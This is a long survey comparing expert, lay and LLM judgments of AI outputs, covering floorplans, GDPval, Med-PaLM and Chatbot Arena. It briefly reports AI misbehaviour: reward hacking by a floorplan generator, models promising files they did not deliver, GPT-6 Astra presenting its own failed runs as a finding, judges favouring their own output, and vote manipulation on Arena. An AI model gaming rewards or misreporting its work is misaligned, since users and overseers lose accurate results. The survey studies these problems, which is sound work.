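Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Floorplan Generation with Space Syntax*, tried to measure usability more directly. Space syntax is a theory of how the connections between spaces affect the way people use a building. One of its measures, integration, is high for a space only a few steps from all the others. In a flat where four rooms open off the living room, the living room is one step from every other room. Each other room is one step from the living room and two steps from the remaining three, an average of 1.75.

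In four collections of homes from 15 countries, shared spaces such as living rooms had the highest typical integration, a measure of how easily a room can be reached from the rest of the home. Shared spaces also ranked highest in plans from HouseDiffusion, a generator that gradually refines room outlines, but by a much smaller margin. In one generated plan, the bathroom was easier to reach than the living room. Jiang and colleagues trained HouseDiffusion further with a reward for making the living room more central, then asked two people outside the project which plans were better suited to everyday use. Each compared plans from before and after the extra training for the same 50 requests, without knowing which was which.

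| Rater | Preferred new version | Preferred old version | No definite choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-estate designer | 34 | 7 | 9 |
| Architecture student | 28 | 14 | 8 |

The automatic measures did not show this improvement. FID worsened from 7.8 to 9.1, and graph edit distance barely changed (2.54 before, 2.57 after). The two raters still favoured the new version among the 22 pairs where it matched the requested connections less well than the old one.

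FID was useful for detecting a different problem. When the researchers rewarded only a central living room, the model increased its reward by making its plans too large, and FID rose to 19.6. A penalty for excess area lowered FID to about 9 with little loss of integration. This fits the earlier finding that metrics are better for detecting obvious damage than for choosing between good outputs.

Integration does not fully explain the raters' choices either. The designer chose the new version in 34 pairs but chose the plan with the more central living room in only 30. In the seven pairs where the designer preferred the old version, its living room was the more central one only three times. The further training may have improved something else the designer noticed, or integration may be only a rough guide to how convenient a home is.

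The designer chose the new version in 83% of definite choices and the student in 67%. With only one person of each kind, this gap could just as well reflect personal taste as experience.

### Furnished rooms

Poorly placed furniture can also make a good-looking room work badly. In *FUNCROOM-AGENT*, Feng, Zuo and colleagues (2026) generated three-dimensional rooms for particular activities. They describe rooms from other systems where a floor lamp blocked the view needed for an eye test, or a sofa faced the wall instead of the bowling lane.

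Five professional interior designers and ten non-experts rated the rooms from 0 to 10 for realism, aesthetics and functionality, without knowing which system had made them. Each person judged the rooms for 20 of the 50 requests from one top view and four side views. For functionality, raters were told to consider whether people could carry out the requested activities, including whether they could reach the furniture and had space to use it.

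The next table shows two of these ratings beside two automatic measures. Object coverage is the share of required objects that are in the room. Access is the share of objects with enough free space around them for someone to use them.

| System | Functionality | Aesthetics | Object coverage | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuncRoom-Agent | 7.9 | 8.3 | 86% | 69% |
| SceneSmith | 6.8 | 7.5 | 69% | 52% |
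| Code as Room | 6.2 | 5.8 | 83% | 34% |
| SceneWeaver | 5.6 | 4.7 | 73% | 35% |
| SceneCode | 5.1 | 6.4 | 50% | 51% |
| SAGE | 4.7 | 5.5 | 49% | 53% |

Raters distinguished attractiveness from functionality, and found SceneCode's rooms more attractive but less functional than Code as Room's. Their ranking of the six systems by functionality agreed well with object coverage (Kendall's τ = 0.73) but hardly at all with access (τ = 0.07). Code as Room scored above average for functionality even though only a third of its objects were easy to use. Raters may have noticed missing furniture more readily than blocked furniture, but six systems are too few for firm conclusions.

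Feng and colleagues collected ratings from both designers and non-experts but report only averages over all 15 people, so their results don't show whether the two groups judged differently. An interior designer might, for example, notice a blocked wardrobe sooner than a casual viewer. If everyone completed the same number of ratings, two thirds of each average comes from non-experts.

### Architects who correct the plans

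The design software company Autodesk has used architects' judgments to train a model as well as to test it. In *FLOORA*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues (2026) generated layouts of apartment buildings, including the flats, corridors and central cores. An early version of the model, trained on synthetic buildings, had recurring problems with circulation, the position of the core and the proportions of the flats. For each building outline, practising architects rated four candidate layouts, ranked them and edited the best one.

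The edits show how an architect would fix the layout, which a ranking does not. The researchers collected about 10,000 edited layouts and 90,000 pairwise preferences. They trained the generator on the edits and used the preferences to train a second model that predicts which layout an architect would choose. In the final stage, they rewarded the generator using this second model and rules that checked for overlaps, gaps and flats below a minimum size.

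Human evaluators chose FLOORA as the best model over much larger general-purpose models in 89.3% of cases. This is strong evidence that the whole training method works, but it does not show how much the architects' preferences contributed, because FLOORA was also trained on millions of synthetic layouts. However, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues found that combining the architects' preferences with the rules generally improved the layouts.

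### Five microscopists and the same images

Lay viewers can see many faults in ordinary pictures, as the crowd workers did when they compared the two versions of the image model Muse. Microscope images are harder to judge because the viewer has to know what the sample could plausibly look like. An electron microscope produces clearer images when it fires more electrons, but the electrons can damage the sample. Researchers therefore use fewer electrons and clean up the noisy image with software. They have no noise-free image of the undamaged sample to compare the result with.

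Channing, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Image-Metadata Pre-Training for Materials Transmission Electron Microscopy*, compared their own image-cleaning program with Noise2Void, an established one. There was no clear winner on the automatic measures, because Noise2Void kept edges in place more accurately while the new program preserved more of their strength. Another measure was how much a program changed the image, so a program that did nothing would have scored perfectly on it.

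Five experimental microscopists then saw noisy images with both cleaned versions, in random order and without names. The printed instructions explain the screen and the zoom controls but do not define what makes one version better.

| Microscopist | Judgments | Chose the new program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 68.5% |
| 2 | 101 | 76.2% |
| 3 | 76 | 85.5% |
| 4 | 73 | 50.7% |
| 5 | 36 | 69.4% |
| All | 486 | 70.2% |

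Microscopist 4 had no preference overall, and a difference this large from the others is unlikely to be chance. The published 95% interval of 66% to 74% is calculated as if all 486 judgments were independent. If each microscopist counts as one observation instead, the average is still 70%, but the interval widens to about 54% to 86%. Microscopists in general probably prefer the new program, but the size of that preference is uncertain.

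Agreement on individual images was mixed. Between pairs of microscopists, κ ranged from −0.05 to 0.63, though many of these values are based on few shared images. At least three people judged 92 of the images, and they were unanimous on 47. Coin tosses would have produced about 20 unanimous images, and people who each independently chose the new program 70% of the time would have produced about 32, so the microscopists shared some judgments about particular images. Channing and colleagues conclude that unanimity was no more common than a coin flip, but they compare the unanimous share with 50%, and three people tossing coins would all agree only a quarter of the time.

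Some of the expert raters in Channing and colleagues' study described Noise2Void's images as sharper but less realistic, and thought it worked better when the original was already fairly clear. Lay viewers might have rated the images higher for their sharpness, but this is a guess because the study included only experts.

The microscopists ranged from 51% to 86%, a spread about twice the gap between the real-estate designer and the architecture student. Any comparison of experts with lay viewers needs enough people in each group to average out such differences. Suppose ten architects and twelve students each compared two systems five times, roughly as in the House-GAN study. If each group varied as much as the microscopists, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the groups only if it were at least about 30 percentage points, which is as large as the gap between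 trained and general readers over prompted AI prose. With 50 comparisons per person, the same panels could detect a gap of about 17 points, and detecting one of 10 points would take nearly 30 people in each group.

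## What do specialists notice in professional work that other raters miss?

Dietitians and psychologists often explain why they chose one answer over another by describing what the advice would do to a client. A diet plan might be dangerous for someone with diabetes, or a list of symptoms might convince an anxious reader that they are ill. Lay raters may not foresee these harms, but few studies have asked specialists and lay raters the same question about the same work. Much of the evidence compares specialists with LLM judges or with other specialists.

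### Dietitians and clinical psychologists

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. The researchers wrote 25 instructions for each field and had two language models, GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5-turbo, respond to each one. For each pair of responses, the specialists chose the better one overall, answered two narrower questions, such as which was more accurate, and gave reasons.

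GPT-4 judged the same pairs twice, once with a standard prompt and once with a prompt telling it to act as an expert in the field. Ten lay raters per field, hired online, then answered only the overall question. The table shows how often each group agreed with GPT-4.

| Raters and GPT-4's prompt | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, standard prompt | 64% | 60% |
| Specialists, expert prompt | 68% | 64% |
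| Lay raters, standard prompt | 80% | 80% |
| Lay raters, expert prompt | 76% | 76% |

The specialists' agreement figures in the paper's abstract, 68% and 64%, come from the expert prompt, while the lay raters' 80% comes from the standard prompt. With the same prompt for both groups, the gap is 16 to 20 points on the standard prompt and 8 to 12 points on the expert prompt.

These gaps may rest on very few instructions. All eight percentages are multiples of 4, probably because each is the share of 25 instructions on which GPT-4 matched a group's majority choice. If so, GPT-4 with the standard prompt matched the dietitians on 16 instructions and the lay raters on 20, and the expert prompt added one match per field. Szymanski and colleagues report the difference between specialists and lay raters as highly significant, but a gap of four instructions out of 25 could easily be chance. Across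 both fields, the standard prompt matched specialists on 31 of 50 instructions and lay raters on 40, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

The study compares each group with GPT-4 but not with the other group. If the percentages do count majority choices, they still limit how much the two groups could have differed. GPT-4's choice differed from the dietitians' on nine instructions and from the lay raters' on five. Because each instruction had only two responses, the groups chose differently wherever exactly one of them differed from GPT-4. That is four instructions if the lay raters' five were all among the dietitians' nine, and 14 if none were. Dietitians and lay raters could therefore have agreed on between 44% and 84% of the instructions.

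### The specialists' reasons

Many of the specialists' written reasons concerned harm. One dietitian objected that a response failed to warn a person with diabetes about the dangers of the ketogenic diet, which is very low in carbohydrates. A psychologist called another response harmful because it gave the reader a probable diagnosis based on a couple of nonspecific symptoms. The psychologist had seen patients arrive with a fixed and possibly wrong idea of their condition as a result of such advice. GPT-4's explanations often missed such problems and repeated details from the responses instead.

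Specialists also judged clarity differently from GPT-4, which tended to treat longer, more detailed responses as clearer. The specialists often preferred short responses and thought about who would read them. One psychologist praised a brief list of symptoms because a longer one might needlessly worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Another preferred a response that simply told the person to get help and develop a treatment plan, because that person did not need an overview of diagnosis and treatment.

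The specialists sometimes preferred more explanation. One dietitian chose a response because it explained why each food was on the menu, which would help the client choose healthy food independently later. GPT-4's judgments matched the specialists' on some points, such as preferring responses that referred people to a professional.

GPT-4's agreement with psychologists on questions about clarity in mental health fell from 70% to 40% when it was told to act as a psychologist. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that it may have favoured more technical responses. There were only about ten such questions, so the drop is about three answers.

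The study shows what specialists noticed and GPT-4 missed, but not what lay raters missed, because lay raters gave only an overall choice without reasons. Lay raters agreed with GPT-4 more often than specialists did, so they may have missed the same things, but some may have noticed the harmful advice and weighed it differently. Szymanski and colleagues think GPT-4 was closer to lay raters because its training relied on lay people's preferences, but they did not test this.

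GPT-4, the study's judge, is also an old model. A newer one would probably be more accurate about diabetes and the ketogenic diet, so it might catch the factual errors. It is less clear that it could also assess how much information an anxious client can take in. Repeating the study with a current model would take little work, because the specialists' votes already exist and only the judge has to be rerun.

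### Clinicians and lay people on the same medical answers

In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023), Karan Singhal, Shekoofeh Azizi and colleagues at Google had clinicians and lay people rate the same answers to 140 medical questions. The answers came from clinicians, the general language model Flan-PaLM, and Med-PaLM, a version of Flan-PaLM adapted to medicine. Clinicians checked the content, while lay raters judged whether an answer addressed what the person wanted to know and whether it was helpful. The table gives the share of answers that received each verdict.

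| Verdict | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Clinician raters* | | | |
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 62% | 93% | 93% |
| Could lead to harm | 30% | 6% | 6% |
| Omits important information | 48% | 15% | 11% |
| Contains incorrect or inappropriate content | 16% | 19% | 1% |
| *Lay raters* | | | |
| Addresses the question's intent | 91% | 94% | 96% |
| Helpful | 61% | 80% | 91% |

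The medical version was much better than Flan-PaLM by most of these measures, and lay raters found it much more helpful. But 19% of its answers contained incorrect or inappropriate content, compared with 16% of Flan-PaLM's and almost none of the clinicians'. A developer with only the lay ratings would have seen the improvement but not the remaining errors.

This does not prove that the lay raters were unable to see the errors, because nobody asked them to look for any. The clinicians, for their part, did not rate helpfulness. Splitting the questions this way makes sense for a product test, since patients can better judge whether an answer helps them and clinicians can better judge whether it is true. But to measure the effect of training, researchers would have to ask both groups all six questions.

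### Work products judged by people in the same occupation

GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of whether models can produce the documents, spreadsheets, slides and other files that professionals are paid to make. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks based on their own work. The public part contains 220 tasks, five from each of 44 occupations, and the average task takes a professional almost seven hours.

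Other professionals in the same occupation then compared unlabeled work from a model and a human professional. Each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt, so each model's result is based on 1,980 comparisons. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading one model took roughly a working year in total.

The blinding was imperfect because Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but did not edit the content. Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, OpenAI's models often used long dashes, and Claude often wrote in the first person.

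In the first results, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. According to the graders, Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently promised a file but didn't deliver it, or ignored the data supplied with the task. GPT-5 followed instructions better and lost mainly because of formatting, with stray black squares in over half of its PDFs.

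Lay raters can see a black square in a document or notice a missing file, but they may more easily miss a wrong calculation in a tax document. GDPval had no lay graders, so it cannot show how many of the professionals' choices depended on their expertise. It does show that professionals also care about presentation. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files as images before submitting them, the black squares disappeared. This prompt, together with some technical changes, raised the model's win rate by about 5 percentage points.

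A second group of professionals reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of these ratings, they preferred GPT-5's work. In about another 29%, they called it bad or catastrophic, with about 3% in the catastrophic category, which covered things like a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer. In most of the rest, they judged it usable but weaker than the professional's. A win rate alone would count a usable but weaker report and a dangerous diagnosis equally as losses.

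### What 71% agreement means for a win rate

Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the professional's was better and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is the average of

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

where H₁ and H₂ are their scores. Two people who pick the same winner get full credit, and a tie against a win gets half. By this measure, human graders agreed 71% of the time.

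Unlike κ, the formula doesn't correct for chance agreement, which is high when one side wins most of the comparisons. Ignoring ties, chance agreement would be 78% for GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of its comparisons, and 52% for GPT-5, which won 39%. This helps explain why graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work is also easier to judge.

Suppose that each task has a verdict most professionals would give, and that each grader independently gives it with probability q. Two graders then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If they agree on 71% of tasks, q is about 0.82, so a single grader departs from the majority view on about 18% of tasks.

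If a model's work is better on a share p of the tasks by the majority's standard, its observed win rate is

w = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) ≈ 0.18 + 0.65p

With this kind of disagreement, a model that was better on every task would win only 82% of comparisons. GPT-5's 39% would mean it was better on about 33% of tasks. Like careless votes, the disagreement makes a model that trails professionals look closer to them than it is.

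This simple model predicts that a new grader would reverse q(1 − q)/0.61 = 24% of GPT-5's losses. In the second look at those losses, the professionals reversed 23%. The formula fails for GPT-4o, whose 12.5% is below the formula's minimum of 18%, so graders must make fewer errors when the AI's work is clearly worse.

The correction is appropriate only if disagreements are mistakes. If two accountants want different things from a report, there is no majority verdict to recover, and 39% is the chance that a randomly chosen professional would prefer GPT-5's work. That figure is also useful, since most work has to please one client or manager.

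Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. The 95% margin of error would be about 2 points either way if all 1,980 comparisons were independent, and almost 7 points if the nine comparisons on each task always gave the same result. With a score of 47.6%, Claude could be slightly behind the professionals or slightly ahead. Results for a single occupation are much less certain because they come from five tasks.

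### The automated grader

Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a grader based on GPT-5 to imitate the professionals. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while they agreed with each other 71% of the time. Chance agreement averages about 61% for the four OpenAI models with published win rates. If that is roughly right for the whole test, the professionals' agreement with each other was about 10 points above chance, and the grader's agreement with them was about 5 points above.

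The grader was also less reliable on the most capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that language models favour their own output. This is a serious weakness for developers, who mostly want to test their newest models. The grader also could not properly grade 12 of the 220 tasks, such as those that required finding music online.

In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) reused the 220 tasks to study how much economic value models produce per unit of energy. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, as the judge. In a check on work by the model GLM 5.2, it gave the same verdict as human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be from about 55% to 84%. Three LLM judges agreed with each other on 72% to 77% of verdicts, so replacing one with another would change about a quarter of them.

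Zeinali and colleagues also included work by experts who had AI assistance in the comparison, alongside work that experts had done alone. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the assisted experts only about half as often as it did the unassisted ones. A claim that a model is "as good as a professional" therefore depends on whether the professional was allowed to use AI.

### Later results

In updated GDPval results, which also use pairwise preferences between the work of models and industry experts, the top model won or tied roughly 74% of comparisons. A 50% share of wins and ties does not mean that a model equals the professionals. A model that wins 40% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 40% is level with them but scores 60%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the public GDPval leaderboard reports both this figure and a plain win rate, and uses the plain win rate by default.

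Newer models have not always received a GDPval score. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its 2026 flagship model, has none in its results tables. The tables do include a score of 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, but another language model, GPT-5.4, graded the responses.

AI models score lower on the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and judge whether a client would accept it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best model when the test began. The gap from GDPval's 74% is probably due more to the projects than to stricter evaluators, since making a three-dimensional model or an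 animation is a different kind of work from writing a memo. The two tests also cover different AI models.

Comparing AI work with a professional's also doesn't show whether the AI work is good enough to use. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks from their workplace, Epoch AI, using the standards they apply to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Yet if a person had submitted the work, Hong and colleagues would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task.

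In one example of a fault that insiders notice, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A reader unfamiliar with such experiments could easily have accepted the finding, because nothing in it looks wrong unless one knows that a low limit can prevent a model from returning an answer.

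Claude Fable 5.1's main fault on a design task was easier to see. It produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style, while a human designer made a simple one.

No task met the standard partly because of how the tasks were selected. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, leaving the tasks that models still fail. In a later round with newer models, none of the six tested met the employee standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

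### Rating a plan before anyone carries it out

Much of a plan's quality depends on what happens when people use it, so a professional can't fully check it in advance the way they can recalculate a finished spreadsheet. A dietitian who prefers one meal plan to another is partly predicting which one the client will follow, and an architect who prefers one floor plan is predicting how people will live in it.

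Two studies of research ideas tested such predictions. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University had 49 researchers in language technology each write a proposal for a new project. A system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. The team used a language model to give all the proposals the same style and format, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing who had written what. These are the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10:

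| Quality | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas chosen by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

In the last column, one of the researchers picked the best AI ideas instead of using an automatic ranking. The AI ideas scored higher on novelty, and the difference was statistically significant in every analysis. The human ideas scored slightly higher on feasibility, but that difference was not reliable. The human ideas were probably not the writers' best, since 37 of the 49 writers said they came up with their idea specifically for the study.

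The reviewers did not agree much about which ideas were good. Si, Yang and Hashimoto split the reviewers in half and tested how well one half's scores identified the ideas that the other half had put at the top or bottom. The scores were right 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same test gave 66% for reviews of finished papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The difference may be partly because finished papers have results that reviewers can check.

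Expected effectiveness is a forecast, and in the sequel, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same team checked how the ideas turned out. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea. The AI had generated 24 of the ideas and people had written the other 19. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the project and wrote a four-page paper. Other researchers then reviewed the papers blind.

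Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall rating. The AI ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas now scored higher on several measures. The new ranking is uncertain because there were only 43 projects, but the larger fall for the AI ideas is good evidence that the first reviewers had overrated them relative to the human ideas.

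Poor execution can't easily explain this, because the researchers received their ideas at random and a weak programmer was as likely to get a human idea as an AI one. Some of the change may be regression to the mean. When reviewers agree as little as these did, a group's high initial average is probably due in part to luck that won't carry over to new reviewers. But novelty scores also fell more for the AI ideas, even though carrying out a project doesn't make its basic idea less original. Reviewers apparently judge even novelty differently when they read a full paper instead of a proposal.

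The second round of scores is still expert opinion, but now about a paper with results. These scores are closer to the outcome, but they don't show whether other researchers would use the method. Each of the 43 projects also took at least 100 hours, for a total of more than 4,300, while a careful review takes about an hour. Researchers who evaluate plans rarely have that much time, but they can carry out a small random sample and check how well the experts' ratings predicted the results. The sample has to be random because if they carry out only the highest-rated plans, they won't learn whether the experts rejected any good ones.

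## Can votes from ordinary users rank AI models?

Chatbot Arena gets free comparisons of AI models from anyone who visits its website, while an expert can spend an hour on a single comparison. Academic researchers launched it in April 2023, and it later became a company, LMArena, now called Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that it collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in its first nine months.

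A visitor types any question and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie, choose "both are bad", or keep chatting with both models before deciding. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and the organisers filter out conversations that mention a model or its maker. Conversations average 1.3 turns.

The Bradley–Terry model then turns the votes into scores. Arena reports them on the scale used in chess, where a lead of d points predicts a win rate of

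P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 100-point lead therefore means winning 64% of decisive votes, and a 10-point lead means winning 51.4%.

### Quick votes and careful ones

To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues selected 160 random battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, as well as between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Two experts judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them. They checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per battle. The table shows how often the judges agreed and how often they would have agreed by chance, given how often each chose GPT-4-Turbo. The chance figures come from the published win rates and ignore ties.

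| Judges | Llama-2-13B battles | Chance | GPT-3.5-Turbo battles | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users and expert 1 | 73% | 75% | 74% | 67% |
| Users and expert 2 | 78% | 73% | 83% | 71% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 90% | 79% | 79% | 76% |

Most of the agreement between users and experts, which Chiang and colleagues describe as high, would be expected by chance because GPT-4-Turbo won so often. On the Llama battles, users agreed with the first expert no more often than chance, so a single user's vote gives little information about which answer an expert would choose.

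The totals are more reassuring, because both groups favored the same model. Users chose GPT-4-Turbo in 81% of the Llama battles and 76% of the GPT-3.5 battles, and experts chose it in 83% to 89%. Careless voting by some users could explain their smaller margins, which Chiang and colleagues mostly attribute to mistakes and overlooked factual errors.

The experts were graduate students at Berkeley, and the questions could be about anything, so the check compares quick votes with careful ones more than lay knowledge with professional knowledge. It also used pairs of models with a clear winner, so it can't show whether users and experts would agree about two closely matched models. If users' mistakes favoured one kind of answer, they could reverse the order of such a pair.

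### Length, formatting and tone

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers and experts judge answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the team that then ran the Arena, estimates how much style affects the ranking. The method, called style control, adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model: the answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The log-odds that model A beats model B become

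(βA − βB) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each β is a model's strength, each z measures how much the two answers differ on one feature, and each γ is the effect of that feature on votes. For length, z starts as the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so a 20-token difference gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The program rescales the features to make their effects comparable, then estimates all the βs and γs together. A model's β is then an estimate of how it would do against opponents whose answers matched its own on these features.

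Length mattered most, with a γ of 0.249, against 0.019 to 0.031 for the formatting features. Between two equally strong models, an answer with a length advantage of one standard deviation would win about 56% of the time. With style control, ChatGPT-4o stayed in first place, but Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Claude 3 Opus rose to 8th when the correction covered only formatting, but just to 14th when it covered only length, so it had probably lost more votes because of plain formatting than because of short answers.

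Style control can also overcorrect, because the regression adjusts for useful length as well as padding. A worked solution to a mathematics problem, for example, is longer than a bare answer and often better. LMSYS acknowledges this and suggests randomised trials, which could show users the same content at different lengths.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, after Chen, Chiang and colleagues noticed that newer models on the Arena wrote more expressively than older ones.

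Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings, goes further and calls the votes mostly wrong. It reviewed 500 of them and disagreed with 52%. That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because people often disagree when they can call a tie, as they did on MT-Bench. Surge's examples of users voting for answers with invented facts are stronger evidence.

### Models made for the Arena

Once a ranking affects sales and investment, companies have a reason to build models that win votes. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its new model Llama 4 Maverick in Arena that differed from the public release. According to Surge AI, the Arena version answered "what time is it?" with bulleted options, bold text and emojis instead of a simple reply.

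LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and promised to update its policies. Willison, a programmer, also quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who said that the released model ranked lower because it was not tuned this way.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the problem went well beyond one model. The paper examined about 2 million battles and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the Arena before releasing Llama 4. Google had tested 10, and academic laboratories none. Companies could publish the score of the version they released and keep the other scores secret.

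Picking the highest-scoring version inflates the score even if all the versions are equally good. If each score has a random error with standard deviation s, the best of 10 scores will be about 1.5s too high on average, and the best of 27 about 2s. To show how large these errors can be, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which makes s about 11, so the best of 27 identical entries would gain roughly 20 points by luck.

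LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the two scores are within each other's margins of error, but picking the best score takes advantage of this kind of error. LMArena's stronger argument is that the gain from picking the best score falls to zero over time as new users vote on the released model. It estimates the initial gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It also objects that the paper's simulated gain of 100 points depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ.

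The two sides disagree more deeply about versions that really differ. Singh and colleagues also entered two variants of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. A 38-point lead like that could last, because new users may prefer the same variant. LMArena thinks it is good for companies to find their best model this way. But the Llama 4 episode shows that companies do not always want to release the version that wins votes.

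Singh and colleagues also found that the Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others'. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the start-up Reka never exceeded 3.3%. Companies whose models appear in more battles get more prompts and votes to train on. When the researchers replaced 70% of a model's fine-tuning data with Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much in the Arena itself. It also says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

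LMArena and the paper disagree about open models' share of battles mostly because they define "open" differently. LMArena puts the share at 40.9% and says the paper puts it at 8.8%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. The paper separately gives 29.7% for models whose weights are public but whose other components are not, which brings the total to 38.5%.

Both sides have a conflict of interest. Many of the researchers who wrote the paper work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and the companies that LMArena ranks also fund it, according to TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly and, if a company tested more than ten versions at once, to call a score provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. It did not agree to publish every private score, which was the first demand in the paper.

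### How much first place means

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that changing the top-ranked model in a set of 57,477 Arena votes required removing only two votes. In those two votes, one version of GPT-4 had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those votes, it overtook another version of GPT-4 to rank first.

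Upsets like these change scores the most because the Bradley–Terry model adjusts scores according to the gap between the actual and predicted results. If an AI model with a 90% chance of winning loses, the gap is 0.9, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equally rated model.

The finding means that the top two models were practically tied, not that the whole ranking is arbitrary, since removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. On MT-Bench, the researchers had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the leader. They suggest that its expert raters and carefully designed questions may explain the difference. But MT-Bench had only six models, and GPT-4's lead over the next one may have been larger.

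Cheating takes more votes, but not many. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which a few hundred fake votes among 1.7 million were enough to change the top ranks. They also cite one in which attackers identified which model had written an answer and voted accordingly.

The top of the ranking was still close in late 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in the week of 16–22 November with 1,527 points, and Gemini 4 Argon had 1,520, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. At that 7-point gap, Carbon would be expected to win 51% of decisive votes against Argon. By the rule given earlier, detecting that advantage in direct comparisons would take about 26,000 votes.

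Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 came seventh with 1,503 points, the same score as its older Claude Opus 4.6, and the models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of each other. In September, IT之家 had reported that Claude Fable 5 was first with 1,507 ± 5 points and Opus 4.6 second with 1,505 ± 4. Those margins of error overlap, so 99,000 votes on the two models had not shown which one voters preferred.

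### Expert prompts and expert voters

Harder questions might separate the best models if everyday ones no longer do. Chiang and colleagues showed this early on when they had a language model compare GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53% on film recommendations.

In November 2025, LMArena launched Arena Expert, a ranking based only on its most difficult prompts. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares it with the general ranking, using style control in both. Grok 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 practically tied in the general ranking, with scores of 1,465 and 1,460, but on expert prompts Claude scored 1,545 and Grok 1,440. With a 105-point gap, Claude would be expected to win 65% of decisive votes. Several versions of GPT-4o scored 29 to 39 points lower on expert prompts than on general ones.

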